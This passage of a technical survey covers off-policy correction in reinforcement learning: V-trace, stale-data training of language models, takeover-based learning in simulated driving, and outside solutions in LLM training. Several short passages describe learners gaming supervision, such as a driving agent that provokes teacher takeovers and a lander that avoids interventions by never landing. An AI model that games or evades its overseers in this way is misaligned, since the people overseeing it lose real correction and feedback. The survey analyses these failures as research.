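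Graves and colleagues also extended the method to the ordinary objective, where the agent controls whole episodes from the start. They reduced the noise by training a function to predict the emphatic weights, and reported that this version matched or beat Off-PAC in every setting they tested.

Another correction estimates the ratio of the two policies' state distributions directly. In the counterexample, the initial policy would spend 45% of its time in S1 and 5% in S2, so the ratios are 3.6 and 0.13. An algorithm can learn these ratios from single transitions, because the reweighted visits to a state must match the reweighted arrivals from preceding states. Each transition needs only one action weight instead of a product of weights over the whole run.

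Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, built a policy gradient method on this idea and proved that it converges. In simulations, the method produced significantly better policies than methods that ignored the mismatch in states. Graves and colleagues caution that estimates of the state distributions can be extremely biased, both by their initial values and by the kind of function used to represent them. The correction is less noisy than a product of weights, but it may converge to the wrong ratio.

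### V-trace: truncated weights

Large training systems have a milder version of the same problem. In *IMPALA* (2018), Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues described a system in which many machines play games and send their runs to a central learner. By the time a run arrives, the learner has usually updated the policy several times. Their correction, V-trace, caps the importance weights before multiplying them. The critic moves its estimate for state $s_t$ towards

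$$V(s_t) + \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1}\min(\bar c, w_i)\Big)\min(\bar w, w_k)\,\big[r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]. \tag{29}$$

Of the two caps, only $\bar w$ changes the values that the critic finally learns. The cap $\bar c$ limits the product, which controls how strongly surprises later in the run affect the estimate for $s_t$. It affects the speed of learning and the noise.

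The critic settles where the weighted errors average to zero. Multiplying $\beta(a\mid s)$ by the capped weight gives $\min(\bar w\,\beta(a\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s))$, so the critic learns the value of a policy with probabilities proportional to that quantity:

$$\pi_{\bar w}(a\mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar w\,\beta(a\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar w\,\beta(b\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\big)}. \tag{30}$$

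The altered policy is the target policy when the cap is very high and the behaviour policy when the cap is near zero. In the two-action case with a cap of 1, the numerators are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so the altered policy takes A one third of the time. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, the critic learns a value of 0.667, which is between the behaviour policy's value of 0.625 and the target policy's value of 0.75.

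The policy update also uses a capped weight. With a baseline of 0.667, the average update is $+0.083$, which has the right sign but is a third smaller than the true gradient of $+0.125$.

In return, the noise falls enormously. The table shows the effective size of a million runs when every step repeats the two-action choice.

| Steps per run | Exact weights | Each weight capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
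| 1 | 750,000 | 964,000 |
| 10 | 56,000 | 695,000 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 162,000 |
| Policy that the weighted average describes | A on 50% of steps | A on 33% of steps |

The error of an estimate comes from noise and bias, and more data reduces only the noise. Capping the importance weights reduces noise but adds bias, because the estimate is then for an altered policy. Capping works well when runs are long and the policies are close, since the noise would otherwise be overwhelming and the altered policy is nearly the intended one. It works badly when a supervisor often acts very differently from the agent, because the altered policy is then far from the intended one, even with unlimited data.

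### Should the state distribution be on-policy at all?

Much of this effort goes into restoring the mix of states that the agent's own policy would visit. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) argue in *Dr Jekyll & Mr Hyde* that this mix is itself a weakness of policy gradient methods. An agent that stops visiting a state also stops learning there, so it may never find out that it stopped too early.

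Suppose that in the two-state world, the bad adviser has stopped giving orders, and the agent now moves on to the second state in only 1% of episodes, where it still chooses at random between the $+10$ and $-10$ actions. The on-policy update for that choice is $0.01\times0.25\times20 = 0.05$. If another policy chose the first action and moved on half the time, the update would be 2.5, and the agent would learn to take the $+10$ action fifty times faster. Weighting whole episodes would multiply this update by $0.01/0.5$ and bring it back to the on-policy value of 0.05.

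Laroche and Tachet des Combes extended the theory to updates that weight states in any way. With exact values and separate parameters for each state, the policy can reach the optimum as long as training never effectively stops updating any state. Their algorithm collects data with two policies, one that pursues reward and one that explores, and trains on a mixture of both. Graves and colleagues cite this work for the point that the weighting can affect the speed of learning even when it doesn't affect the final policy.

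The argument applies when each state has its own parameters, which isn't true of the three-state counterexample. When states share parameters, the agent has to do worse in some states to do better in others, and it should favor the states it will visit. An outsider who brings the agent to neglected states can therefore speed up learning or distort it, depending on how well the network distinguishes those states.

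### Off-policy sampling to get on-policy data

Corrado and Hanna change how the agent collects data instead of weighting the data afterwards. Their method, PROPS, adjusts the behaviour policy during collection to even out the chance imbalances described earlier, so that the combined data match the target policy more closely.

The adjustment uses the average score, which is zero by (6) when the action frequencies in the data match the policy. If a fifty-fifty policy has drawn A four times in ten, the average score's component for A is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. PROPS starts from a copy of the current policy and takes gradient steps against the average score, which makes A more likely in the next draws. Clipping and a penalty on the distance from the current policy keep the adjustment small. In simulated control tasks, PROPS reduced the sampling error and let the agent learn from less data than ordinary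 PPO needs.

The learner then needs no importance weights, even though the data come from a different policy. PROPS can control the action frequencies only because it chooses the actions. A human who intervenes has no reason to balance the frequencies, although the agent could in principle use the steps it controls to compensate for actions the human overrides too often.

### Stale answers in language model training

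Reinforcement learning for language models raised these questions again on a much larger scale. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and an answer can contain up to tens of thousands of them. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rest of the update resembles PPO.

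*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons the data can be off-policy. First, generating answers is slow, so many systems keep generating with an older copy of the model while training continues. Second, generation and training usually run in different programs. Even with identical parameters, these programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because they carry out the calculations differently.

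Small differences compound over a long answer. Suppose the ratio between the two programs' probabilities for each token varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 1%. For an answer of 16,384 tokens, the maximum in one of Ritter and colleagues' experiments, the second moment of the product of these ratios is about 5, and it rises to about 700 if the standard deviation is 2%.

Most systems therefore weight each token separately. If $\beta$ is now the policy of the program that writes the answers, the contribution of token $y_t$ in an answer to prompt $x$ is

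$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\,\min\big(w_t\hat A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big), \tag{31}$$

where $w_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is PPO's usual ratio. The fraction in front corrects for the difference between the writing program and the trainer. Capping that fraction gives truncated importance sampling. Like Off-PAC's weight, it corrects the current action but not the text that led up to it.

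Some systems instead delete tokens, or entire answers, when the ratio is too extreme, which is a form of selection bias. In the two-action case, deleting every sample with a weight above 1.5 would remove all the A's, so the remaining data would no longer cover that action.

Other engineers try to make the two programs' results match, for example by changing the precision of their arithmetic. Ritter and colleagues object that this makes generating answers slower and doesn't help with answers from an older model.

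### What happens without a correction

Ritter and colleagues cite measurements that link sudden increases in the KL divergence between the writing program and the trainer to the collapse of GRPO runs. Controlled experiments with stale data also suggest that this mismatch harms training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy after 1,600 updates fell for all three algorithms when the number of updates on each batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. This counts as a controlled test only if nothing else varied.

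Even at 16 updates, the correction method in that study accepted 80% to 95% of tokens as still on-policy. But if each token were accepted independently with probability 0.95, only 0.6% of 100-token answers would have every token accepted.

In *Sampler Replay* (2026), the trainer made 64 updates on each collection of answers, so the data were up to 63 updates old. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a small model learned only when the algorithm used truncated weights or a similar way to reduce the influence of mismatched samples. Subtracting the average score, called score centering, was not enough on its own. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, only one combination of methods raised the reward.

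These weights may help for a reason unrelated to correcting the distribution. *Sampler Replay* points out that they shrink the updates, which acts like a lower learning rate and slows the trained policy's drift from the policy that generated the data. Comparing them with an unweighted run at a lower learning rate would help separate the two effects.

A faulty baseline can also make off-policy data look more harmful than it is. *Probe the Harness* (2026) traces a drop in one stale-data run to the denominator of the importance weight. The program had recomputed the old tokens' probabilities with the learner's model instead of using those of the model that generated them. The ratio therefore showed no mismatch, clipping never took effect, and the run trained without off-policy correction. The drop disappeared when truncated importance sampling replaced this ratio. Recomputing the probabilities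 this way is the same error as logging an operator's action with the agent's probability. The documentation of verl, a widely used training library, describes the recomputed ratio as a common pattern.

### Training on stale answers without weights

Ritter and colleagues avoid importance weights by changing the objective. Their method, OAPL, maximises reward minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence from the policy $\beta$ that wrote the answers. The best policy for that objective satisfies

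$$\kappa\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y\mid x)}{\beta(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^\ast(x), \qquad V^\ast(x) = \kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\beta}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}\big]. \tag{32}$$

OAPL estimates $V^\ast$ from a group of answers and trains the model to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. At $\pi^\ast$ the difference is zero for every answer, so the same policy is optimal no matter how often each answer appears in the data. This still requires coverage and a model that can satisfy the equation for all answers at once, much as Off-PAC needs a policy flexible enough to suit every state.

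The constant $\kappa$ determines how far the model moves from the data. If $\beta$ takes A, worth 1, on 25% of steps and B, worth 0.5, on the rest, the optimal policy takes A 48% of the time at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 98% at $\kappa = 0.1$.

In mathematics training, OAPL updated the copy of the model that generates answers only once every 50 steps, yet outperformed GRPO with importance weights, whose data were at most one step old. In programming, OAPL matched or slightly outperformed a model called DeepCoder with about 200,000 training answers instead of 650,000, even though its data were up to about 400 updates old. The programming result is for the best of four checkpoints, and DeepCoder scored lower in this test than in its original report. Because both comparisons change the objective as well as the age of the data, they show that training can succeed on very stale answers, but not that staleness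 is harmless to GRPO.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, found that OAPL's target is less stable than (32) suggests. Let $u = \pi/\beta$ be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability, and let $A$ be its advantage. They prove that the stationary policy satisfies

$$\log u + \tau u = A/\kappa, \tag{33}$$

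where $\tau$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\tau = 0$, this is the intended policy. If $\tau$ is positive, the policy is more cautious about the best answers. For $A/\kappa = 5$, the factor $u$ is 148 at $\tau = 0$ but only 3.7 at $\tau = 1$. If $\tau$ is negative, the policy favours the best answers even more strongly than intended, and small errors in the advantage can have large effects.

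With exact values $\tau$ would be zero, but estimating $V^\ast$ from a small group makes $\tau$ negative. OAPL's implementation uses a larger $\kappa$ for the advantage than for the penalty, which raises $\tau$. Sakhi and colleagues propose the advantage $r - \bar r + \kappa$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and prove that it keeps $\tau$ at 1 or more. Adding a constant to every advantage would not change the average gradient in on-policy training, but here it changes the policy that training aims for, because the scores of another policy's answers do not average to zero.

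In tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, OAPL became unstable when $\kappa$ was small or when the data were up to 256 updates old. The version with the shifted advantage stayed stable and reached higher accuracy.

### Strictly on-policy runs

Another option is to avoid stale data altogether. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday applications by writing code. They used each batch of attempts for exactly one update, then generated the next batch with the updated model. PPO's ratio is then always 1 and clipping has no effect, which they report confirming in the training logs.

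The model completed 86.9% of the tasks in the normal test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for such agents, and topped the benchmark's public leaderboard in February 2026. Its training also used large groups of attempts per task and a penalty for diverging from the original model, so the score doesn't show how much on-policy data contributed. OAPL has a similar penalty, measured from the model that generated the data. These penalties may explain part of the success of both methods, even though they treat stale data in opposite ways.

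A logged ratio of 1 is good evidence that the trainer and the program that generated the text agree only if the denominator is the probability that the generating program used. If the trainer recomputes that probability with its own software, the numerator and denominator are the same calculation before the first update, so the ratio is 1 even if the two programs disagree.

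## Teacher takeovers in simulated driving

When a driving instructor grabs the wheel, there is no record of the action probabilities that importance weights require. Researchers study learning from these takeovers in simulators such as MetaDrive, which generates road networks with traffic and obstacles. The learner controls the steering, throttle and brake. A teacher, either a person or a trained policy, takes over when the learner's driving looks bad. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained learners on 100 scenes and tested them without the teacher on 50 others. The learner earns reward for progress along the route and 20 points for arriving. Each collision adds 1 to a separate safety cost.

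### The gradient when two drivers share the wheel

Suppose the teacher takes over in state $s$ with probability $G(s)$ and then follows a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{teach}}$. The executed actions come from the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = G(s)\,\pi_{\text{teach}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-G(s)\big)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s). \tag{34}$$

As in the two-action example, only $\pi_\theta$ contains the learner's parameters, so the score of an executed action is

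$$\nabla\log\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = \frac{(1-G(s))\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s). \tag{35}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that the learner, rather than the teacher, chose action $a$. Setting it to 1 for the learner's steps and 0 for the teacher's therefore gives the same gradient on average. This assumes that the teacher stays the same during training and bases its decision to take over only on the state. The gradient is that of the return under the teacher's supervision.

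The learner therefore gets no direct signal in the situations where it erred. Earlier steps still get credit for what followed, so it can learn to avoid those situations, but not how to get out of them. The simulated drone of Wang and colleagues shows what this can cost. They trained it with PPO, left out the overridden steps and subtracted 5 points for every step that the expert flew. The drone flew acceptably with the expert on hand. On its own, it collided in 42% of test flights, compared with 22.5% for ordinary PPO, which had learned from real collisions. Imitating the expert on overridden steps brought the rate down to 0%. (Each figure comes from ten test scenes and the last five evaluations.)

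Peng and colleagues' teacher also looks at the learner's proposal. It rejects any action to which its own policy gives a probability below a threshold $\eta$. The chance of a takeover is then the total probability of the proposals it would reject, which depends on the learner's parameters:

$$F_\theta(s) = \sum_{a\ \text{rejected}}\pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad \text{score of a takeover} = \nabla\log F_\theta(s). \tag{36}$$

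This score is the average score of the rejected proposals, so overridden steps no longer contribute zero. Dropping those steps would bring back the selection bias of the two-action example.

Keeping the takeover steps in the update is also risky, because it can reward the learner for provoking takeovers. Suppose the learner proposes to swerve 40% of the time and to stay in lane otherwise, and the teacher rejects every swerve. The teacher drives better, so a takeover leads to a return of 10 and staying in lane leads to 8. The gradient for swerving is $0.4\times0.6\times(10-8)=+0.48$, so the learner learns to propose swerving more often.

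### Why most of this work uses off-policy critics

Ma and colleagues give the masked gradient as their reason for avoiding policy gradient methods. An off-policy critic can learn from the teacher's steps too. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) then improves the policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{stored data},\ a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where the second term rewards varied actions. The program takes a stored state, draws a new action from the current policy and looks up its estimated value. This works in states where the teacher was driving, and it requires no importance weight. The program can also reuse old takeovers many times, which matters because a human teacher's time is expensive.

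Coverage is again the weak point. If the teacher always brakes before a junction, the critic has to estimate the value of driving straight through without any examples of it. If that estimate is too high, the policy will move towards driving straight through.

### EGPO: takeovers triggered by an unlikely action

Peng and colleagues call their method expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO). It stores the executed action with a flag for takeovers and trains with SAC. It adds a term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, to deal with the missing data. In states where the teacher took over, this term lowers the estimated values of the learner's own actions and raises those of the teacher's actions.

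A second critic predicts how many overridden steps will follow. The policy update subtracts that prediction times a multiplier, which rises when an episode has more than 20 overridden steps and falls when it has fewer. According to the paper, the program stores the penalty for each takeover with the teacher's action, although the learner's rejected proposal caused the takeover.

The table gives results from tests run without a teacher. Each learner trained for about 200,000 steps with five random seeds. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded driving, used 250,000 steps from the teacher.

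| Method | Return | Safety cost per episode | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (PPO with a safety constraint, long training) | 392 | 1.26 | 86% |
| PPO, collisions penalised | 294 | 3.93 | 41% |
| PPO with a safety constraint | 288 | 1.03 | 43% |
| SAC, collisions penalised | 346 | 8.68 | 68% |
| Behaviour cloning | 362 | 0.13 | 57% |
| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO without the takeover penalty | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |

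EGPO nearly matched its teacher's success rate with less than half the safety cost, and its safety cost during training stayed close to zero. The comparison with PPO is uneven because EGPO's teacher was itself a PPO agent with far more training. Even with more data, though, PPO improves slowly. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports that PPO reached only a 44% success rate in MetaDrive after a million steps, with a total safety cost of about 45,000 during training.

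The last row of the table shows the swerving example on a real task. Without the penalty, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road, and the teacher took over very often. Peng and colleagues conclude that the learner had come to exploit the teacher's driving. The critic's lack of data on rejected actions may also have contributed.

Another experiment used a human teacher on a single map. The learner succeeded in 90% of test episodes after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of about 6. SAC with a safety constraint took 185,000 steps to reach 94%. The reported spread of 30 percentage points matches the standard deviation of individual pass-or-fail episodes at a 90% success rate, so the result appears to come from one training run.

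EGPO also has a theorem about safety during training. If the teacher makes an unsafe choice with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the expected discounted number of failures is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\Big),$$

where $K_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the teacher accepts in any state. A stricter threshold makes the bound smaller. However, the proof assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1. For continuous steering commands, a narrow bell curve breaks that assumption.

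### TS2C: takeovers triggered by a lower value

EGPO's rule works badly with a mediocre teacher, because the teacher blocks anything it would not do itself. Peng and colleagues found that teachers with success rates of 60% and 30% produced worse learners. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher behind a slow car. Whenever the learner tries to overtake, the teacher takes over, because it would have followed the car.

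Their method, teacher-student shared control (TS2C), compares values instead of actions. The teacher takes over when

$$V_{\text{teach}}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_{\text{teach}}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon. \tag{37}$$

Here $Q_{\text{teach}}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher drives from then on. The learner may overtake as long as each step of the manoeuvre loses no more than $\varepsilon$ in expected return.

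The teacher first drives for 50,000 steps with added noise, and ten networks learn to estimate the teacher's values from that data. The teacher also takes over when their estimates differ too much, since the car is then probably in an unfamiliar situation. TS2C stores the executed action, the reward, the next state and whether the teacher takes over in that next state. If it does, the program subtracts 1 from the reward of the step before, to penalize the action that led to the takeover.

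The two methods also train their critics differently. EGPO draws the next action in its learning target from the learner's policy, as proposed-action Sarsa does. TS2C draws that action from the mixture of the learner's and teacher's policies, so its critic estimates the value of the two driving together.

#### What the bound covers

Since the learner can lose at most $\varepsilon$ on each step it drives, the losses add up to a bound on the return of the mixture:

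$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{teach}}) - \frac{(1-b)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \tag{38}$$

where $b$ is the discounted share of steps that the teacher drives. (Xue and colleagues weight this share by how much the two policies differ, and their appendix leaves out the factor $1-b$. The argument supports the plain share.) The proof assumes that the teacher's values are exact, while the program has only the networks' estimates.

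With the paper's settings of $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of close to 120 when takeovers are rare. A teacher that earns 1 point per step has a discounted return of at most 100, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful for that teacher.

The bound also doesn't cover the learner driving alone. For that case, Xue and colleagues bound the gap between the mixture and the learner by $b R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average difference between the two policies, measured on a scale from 0 to 2. Here $b$ is their weighted share and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. At $b = 0.05$ the factor is $500R_{\max}$, while the largest possible return is $100R_{\max}$, so this second bound rules nothing out unless the average difference is below 0.2.

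#### Can the learner surpass its teacher?

The mixture can outperform the teacher without violating (38). For takeovers triggered by a differing action, Xue and colleagues prove both a lower and an upper bound, and they conclude that a weak teacher limits the mixture's performance. But the upper bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the theorem alone still allows the mixture to do much better than the teacher.

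The better evidence comes from experiments in MetaDrive, where TS2C reached similar returns within 200,000 steps with strong, medium and weak PPO teachers. These returns were well above the weaker teachers' own. EGPO did much worse with the medium and weak teachers. TS2C also achieved higher returns than PPO and SAC trained without a teacher, with a lower safety cost during training. These results come from four seeds per method.

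EGPO's takeover rate stayed high, while TS2C's fell quickly once the learner began to drive, partly because Xue and colleagues chose thresholds that kept its average below 5%. EGPO's rule is also sensitive to how random the teacher is. A SAC teacher varied its actions less than a PPO teacher, so it gave most of the learner's proposals a very low probability and took over constantly. But on a simple pendulum task with one-dimensional actions, EGPO did best.

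### Guidance from a language model

A language model can act as the teacher, although it is too slow to steer at every step. In Ma and colleagues' GuidedSAC, one model looks at images and data from the latest run and decides whether the learner needs help. Another writes a short program to provide it, and SAC learns from the executed actions. The tests did not include driving.

In the continuous control tasks, the program adds a correction to the learner's action instead of replacing it. The executed action still depends on the learner's parameters, so the rule that overridden steps contribute nothing does not apply.

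In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. SAC alone learned to stand still, which saves fuel. With guidance from step 50,000 to 53,000, the learner reached the top almost at once and could still do so after the guidance ended. SAC with a bonus for visiting new states needed about 80,000 steps. On a simulated humanoid, guidance did not help until the robot could roughly keep its balance.

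Ma and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the best policy if the guided policy is at least as good as the learner's own in every state. The guide need not be optimal, but it has to stop once the learner is better. As they argue, the guide can always choose not to intervene, but it has to know when the learner has become better. In MountainCar, guidance that lasted too long slowed learning.

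### Learning from the fact of being interrupted

A takeover is also informative when the teacher drives poorly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. Imitating the driver would teach the car to brake late and hard, when it would be better for the car to learn to avoid such situations.

Their method ignores the task's reward and instead gives a reward of $-1$ to the step before each takeover and 0 to every other step. An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the data. Takeovers are therefore the only training signal, whereas research on safe interruptibility tries to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. The teacher has to notice bad driving but doesn't have to drive well. In robotics tasks, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, which imitates the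 teacher's corrections.

Peng and colleagues had tried something similar by setting EGPO's task reward to zero. The learner still succeeded in 79% of test episodes. They describe takeovers as the learner's only training signal, but the conservative term, if they kept it, would also have favoured the teacher's actions.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show when this approach fails. Only the best policy avoids takeovers if the teacher steps in at every departure from the best action. But a teacher who prevents only one particular mistake leaves a great many policies that avoid takeovers, including useless ones. In a simulated moon landing, the teacher stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

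Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already knows something about the task, usually from imitation, and penalises departures from it:

$$\text{reward} = -\phi(s,a) - \omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big), \tag{39}$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, this selects one close to $\pi_0$. With takeovers triggered by a gap in value, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the teacher reacted 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%.

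How well RIFT works depends on what the starting policy has already learned. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and landed about half the time, RIFT barely improved it. All their teachers were simulated, and none of the tasks involved driving.

They also found that a learner can come to avoid takeovers even without a penalty. This happens when the program treats a takeover as the end of the episode, because the learner then loses all later reward. RIFT therefore adds the estimated value of the next state, as though the episode had continued.

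### Fewer takeovers need not mean better driving

An agent can avoid takeovers without making progress, as the hovering lander does and a parked car would. Safety cost has the same weakness. In Peng and colleagues' tests, behaviour cloning had the fewest collisions, but it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO, and completed far fewer routes.

The takeover rate also depends on the teacher and the road. Wang and colleagues' rate never reached zero because their simulated expert sometimes stepped in when the drone would have avoided the obstacle by itself. In *From Learning to Mastery*'s real-world test, the rate jumped at around 50,000 steps because the researchers had added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles.

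*InterScenes* (2026), a dataset for testing automated driving, suggests that takeovers tend to happen at dangerous moments. The shortest time to a predicted collision with the other road user had a median of 0.97 seconds in episodes with a takeover and 2.99 seconds in ordinary encounters. However, some takeovers happened at low physical risk because the driver expected trouble.

Taking over too early can also make the training data worse. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a large driving model in rounds, each with about 40,000 samples from takeovers and 10,000 from the moments before them. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examines why a version of that method without reinforcement learning did worse than RoG-DAgger itself. Changing that version's teacher did not help, as its driving score went from 87.6 to 86.8. A shortage of data was not the problem either, because that version had collected about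 three times as many samples as RoG-DAgger. The paper's hypothesis is that frequent, premature takeovers kept the learner out of the dangerous situations where it most needed correction.

A fairer test removes the teacher and measures progress and collisions separately, as in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), which uses human teachers. The paper reports the share of training steps that people drove, but evaluates the finished policy driving alone, by how much of the route it completes and how often it succeeds.

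## Outside solutions and corrections in language model training

During training, a stronger model can write all or part of an answer for the language model being trained (the student), much as a driving teacher takes the wheel. The teacher's takeover usually prevents a crash, whereas the stronger model supplies a correct answer that the student would almost never find by itself.

### Why GRPO stalls on hard problems

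GRPO, as described earlier, scores each of a model's $N$ answers to a problem against the others, so it needs no critic. Here a program checks each final result and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}, \tag{40}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) classes GRPO as on-policy because its data never come from an entirely different policy.

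If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is $+2.65$ and each wrong answer's advantage is $-0.38$. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts gets all eight wrong in 92% of groups.

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) examined which problems Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes learned to solve by training on their own answers. Before this training, models of every size could already solve most of these problems at least once in 16 attempts.

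In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems. When the model had only its own answers to learn from, it learned on the easier set, but its training reward fell to zero on the harder one. With outside solutions mixed in, the reward rose steadily on both.

### LUFFY: one outside solution per group

LUFFY, a method by Yan and colleagues, uses seven of the student's own answers and one solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They kept only DeepSeek-R1 solutions with a correct final result, so these always earn a reward of 1.

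The program computes advantages over the whole group of eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If $m$ of the student's seven answers are correct, the outside solution has an advantage of $(7-m)/8$. This is 0.875 when all seven answers are wrong and zero when all seven are correct, so the outside solution has less influence as the student learns to solve the problem.

The objective adds a term for the outside solution to the usual GRPO terms for the student's answers:

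$$J(\theta) = \frac1Z\Big[\sum_t f(\hat w_t)\,\hat A_{\text{out}} + \sum_i\sum_t \min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\Big], \qquad \hat w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}. \tag{41}$$

$Z$ is the total number of tokens, and $f$ is a function that adjusts the weight $\hat w_t$. The simplest version, which Yan and colleagues call Mixed-Policy GRPO, uses $f(\hat w) = \hat w$. Its weight applies to each token separately, like the weights for stale answers.

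In practice the program sets the teacher's probability to 1 for every token, because the two models may split text into tokens differently, which makes the true probabilities awkward to compute, and because published collections of solutions usually don't include them. The weight is then the student's probability for the teacher's token.

#### Why unlikely tokens get little gradient

Suppose the student gives the teacher's next token probability $\pi$. If the importance ratio has a denominator of 1 and no adjustment is made, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $\pi(1-\pi)\hat A$. At $\pi = 0.01$ this is $0.0099\hat A$, while plain imitation, which maximises the log-probability, gives 0.99. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the weight nearly vanishes on the tokens that contain what the student has yet to learn.

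Importance weights recover the gradient that the student would get from its own answers. On a problem the student almost never solves, that gradient is close to zero, so a small weight on an outside solution is expected. A fully corrected outside solution can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate but cannot make the true gradient larger, so the student has to follow a different gradient to learn quickly from the teacher.

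LUFFY therefore uses the shaping function $f(x) = x/(x+\gamma)$ with $\gamma = 0.1$. Its derivative, $\gamma/(x+\gamma)^2$, multiplies the gradient. The table gives the resulting gradient for the teacher's token when the advantage is 1.

| Student's probability for the token | Plain weight | With shaping | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.990 |
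| 10% | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

Shaping strengthens the gradient for tokens with probability below about 22% and weakens it above that. It increases the gradient by at most tenfold, so a token at 0.1% still gets only a hundredth of the gradient that imitation would give it. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), which trains models on new facts, objects that LUFFY's gradient stays small when the weight is tiny, however large the advantage. Its own method drops the weight and imitates the outside answer in proportion to the answer's advantage.

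#### The bias this adds

The fixed denominator and the shaping function each change what the student learns. Suppose two tokens are equally good, with an advantage of 1 each. The teacher picks the first 90% of the time, and the student picks each half the time. With exact weights of $0.5/0.9$ and $0.5/0.1$, the two contributions cancel, as they should. With a denominator of 1, the update for the first token's logit is

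$$0.9\cdot0.5\cdot0.5 - 0.1\cdot0.5\cdot0.5 = +0.20.$$

The student moves towards the solution the teacher favours, even though it is no better than the others. A constant reward was harmful in the two-action example for the same reason.

Shaping adds a bias towards tokens to which the student assigns low probability. If the teacher picks both tokens equally often and the student picks the second nine times as often as the first, the plain update is zero, while the shaped update is $0.5\,(0.225-0.009) = +0.108$ in favour of the first. Both biases make the student partly imitate the teacher, which is useful if the teacher's behaviour is worth copying.

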